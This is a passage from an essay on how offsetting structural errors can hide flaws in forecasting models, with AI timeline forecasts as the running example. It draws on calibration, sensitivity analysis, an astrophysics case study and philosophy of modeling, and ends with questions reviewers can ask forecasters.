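The discrepancy is an unknown function of the conditions, usually modeled as a Gaussian process, which is a flexible random curve. A statistician estimates it along with the model's parameters, so the parameters no longer have to compensate for every fault in the equations.

A discrepancy term can't reveal errors that offset each other. In the toy forecast with s = 2a, the model's output is perfect, so the estimated discrepancy would be zero.

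In *Learning About Structural Errors in Models of Complex Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Levine and colleagues (2024) prefer to put correction terms inside the model, where the errors arise. A correction added to the final output lumps all the errors together and can improve predictions only of the output it was fitted to. In the toy model, their approach would mean one correction for compute and another for automation. But data on x alone give only indirect evidence about either correction, so the reviewer would still want to measure compute and automation separately.

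Prediction outside the range of the data remains hard. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split the discrepancy into the error that would remain with the true parameter values and the error that comes from using wrong ones. Their method predicted how mirrors used in chipmaking behave at temperatures far above those in the data, and did much better than existing methods. To separate the two errors, it requires the first to average to a preset value, zero by default, over chosen parts of the data. A default of zero may be reasonable for a well-studied mirror, but for an AI forecast it would come close to assuming that the model's structural errors cancel, which is what the reviewer is trying to test.

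Modelers use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs matter most to a model's output, often by changing one input at a time and holding the rest fixed. In a discussion with titotal, for example, a reader of the AI Futures Model's website changed one parameter so that each doubling of the time horizon was as hard as the last. In the resulting forecast, the automated coder did not arrive until 2042.

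*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that changing one input at a time is inefficient. The possible values of the inputs form a box with the central values in the middle. Every run that changes only one input lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box. With two inputs, the ball is a circle that fills 79 percent of the box. With ten, it fills 0.25 percent, and with the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, less than a quadrillionth. The input combinations for which the errors would stop cancelling are mostly in the corners, outside the ball.

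Global methods vary all the inputs together. The most common one calculates Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of the output among the inputs. An input's main index is the share it explains alone, and its total index adds the share from its interactions with other inputs. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) notes that the difference between the two measures those interactions.

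If the nine combinations in the toy table are equally likely, s explains 47 percent of the variance in progress after 5 years, a explains 52 percent, and their interaction explains less than 1 percent. These shares show that both inputs matter, but they have no sign, because variance is an average of squares. They therefore can't show that the two inputs affect progress in opposite directions.

The usual formulas for Sobol' indices also apply only to independent inputs, as *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) states. If s were always twice a, progress after 5 years would always be 10, and there would be no variance to divide between them. A reviewer should use Sobol' indices to choose which parameters to vary and then look at the map.

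### A method for models that are all wrong

A method from November 2026 directly addresses errors that compensate for each other. In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the mass of the black hole at the center of the galaxy NGC 4697. Astronomers infer this mass from the speed of the gas orbiting nearby, which depends on the mass of both the black hole and the surrounding stars. A model that assigns too little mass to the stars will therefore assign too much to the black hole.

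The researchers compared five models of the stars. Two took the distribution of the stars from images, and three derived it from the motion of the gas. All five used the same simplified formula for how the gas gets dimmer away from the center. Their mass estimates differed by 2 to 20 times as much as their stated uncertainties allowed.

For each model, the researchers first calculated an influence map, which shows how much the estimated mass would move if any one data point changed. This took 512 runs of each model for each set of data, compared with about a million for the original fit. They then replaced the suspect brightness formula with a flexible one, refitted that part alone, and recorded how the simulated data changed. They combined those changes with the influence map to calculate the error in the mass that the formula had caused. They repeated the calculation on 200 simulated sets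 of data to see how large a shift noise could produce.

For the blurrier of two observations, the formula had made the mass 22 to 66 percent too high in all three models that inferred the stars from the gas. It had almost no effect in the two models based on images. Yantovski-Barth and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of stars in the more flexible models had shifted to compensate for the wrong brightness, which improved the fit but made the mass wrong. This is a good reason not to give the best-fitting model the most weight.

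After the correction, each of the three models gave consistent masses for the different observations. The five models still differed from one another by about 20 percent for the sharper observation and for the two combined, so the brightness formula was not the only fault. The correction may also be unreliable for one model, because the method assumes that small changes in the data have proportional effects. The method tests only the part that someone suspects, so it did not check the shared assumption that the gas moves in circles in a thin disc.

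AI forecasters can't copy all of this. The astronomers had at least 100,000 measurements in each dataset, whereas titotal had 11 points on METR's chart to fit, and many parameters in AI forecasting models come from judgment instead of a fit. But a reviewer can borrow the central idea by replacing one suspect part with something more flexible, holding the rest fixed and seeing how far the forecast date moves.

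### Objections to the procedure

Authors may object that correcting one error makes their forecast worse, as correcting only the slowdown does in the toy forecast. That is a good reason not to replace the forecast with a half-corrected one. The test is still worth running, because without it no one would discover that the forecast depends on the second error. The authors can keep the old date for now and publish the partial corrections beside it.

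A deeper objection is that some models have no separate parts to correct. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (Rice 2019) argues that in many of the best scientific models, nobody can separate what the accurate parts contribute from what the false assumptions contribute. Its main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The law's derivation assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and move at random. Rice argues that the mathematics depends on these assumptions, so they aren't harmless additions to an accurate core.

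But physicists have corrected two of the ideal gas law's assumptions separately. The law ignores the space that molecules take up, which raises the pressure, and the attraction between them, which lowers it. At the Boyle temperature, about 54 °C for nitrogen, these two errors nearly cancel over a range of pressures, and physicists know that the cancellation fails when the gas is much hotter or colder. Rice could fairly answer that the corrected law still treats the molecules' motion as random, and that nobody can remove that assumption and keep the rest.

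Some assumptions in AI forecasting models are easier to change than others. A reviewer can add a compute slowdown to a model, but can't easily remove the assumption that a single number describes research effort. A reviewer can test that kind of assumption only by comparing the model with one that uses different equations. Rice's argument that errors can't be separated weakens the offsetting-error defence more than it weakens the test procedure, because anyone who says that two errors are the same size has already separated them.

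Parker (2020) argues in *Model Evaluation* that a model need only be adequate for its purpose, and that a modeler can achieve this by keeping every error small or by "allowing larger errors but ensuring that they mostly cancel out". On this view, a large error in one part of a model is not evidence against the model if another part systematically compensates for it.

The word "ensuring" is important because Parker distinguishes a model that succeeds once from a model that is very likely to succeed throughout a type of use. If s turns out to be 0.2 and a 0.1, the toy forecast is adequate in the first sense. It is not adequate in the second sense as a method for dating AI progress to within six months, because it is that accurate in only three of the nine cases in the table.

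The forecast's purpose also determines which tests matter. Someone who wants only the predicted date can tolerate offsetting errors that would make an estimate of a compute freeze's effects unreliable. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes climate scientists who gave some models less or no weight when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables.

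The shortage of past data is harder to get around. AI did little AI research before 2025, so reviewers can't run most of the backtests they would like. Parker recommends indirect tests instead, under conditions that resemble the real ones, but warns that they support a model only weakly if the differences are important. The shortage also weakens the case that the errors cancel at least as much, because there is no record of them cancelling either. New data can quickly help if someone measures the parts of the forecast. In the toy forecast, one year of compute figures reveals a doubled slowdown that is barely visible in x.

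Reviewers may reasonably worry that testing is too much work for a forecast that someone made in an afternoon. With five known errors, testing every combination takes 32 runs, but correcting each error alone and then all together takes only seven, including the original. For a simple model, those seven runs take about an hour. Parker notes that evaluation need not always be stringent and that more care is worthwhile when wrongly trusting a model could do serious damage. A blog post about next year's benchmark scores doesn't need a map of the parameters, but a forecast that a government uses to decide how long to restrict compute should have one.

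### What to ask for when nobody can run the tests

Sometimes the authors have no working model, or the reviewer has no access to it. The reviewer can then ask them to report five things:

- the direction and rough size of each known error, and where the size came from, even if it is a guess
- why the errors should be the same size, such as a shared cause, a fit to data or plain judgment
- the conditions under which they expect the errors to cancel
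- the range of dates if the sizes vary independently
- a measurement, with a deadline, that would make them withdraw the claim.

The forecaster who gave the 2035 date could answer that tighter budgets might delay the machine by 1 to 5 years, and that help from early machines might bring it forward, also by 1 to 5 years. Both ranges are guesses, and the forecaster knows of no reason for the errors to match. The machine could therefore arrive at any time from 2031 to 2039, and the forecast does not apply if budgets are cut. If budgets grow at less than half their past rate for the next two years and engineers report no extra help from early machines, the forecaster will withdraw the date.
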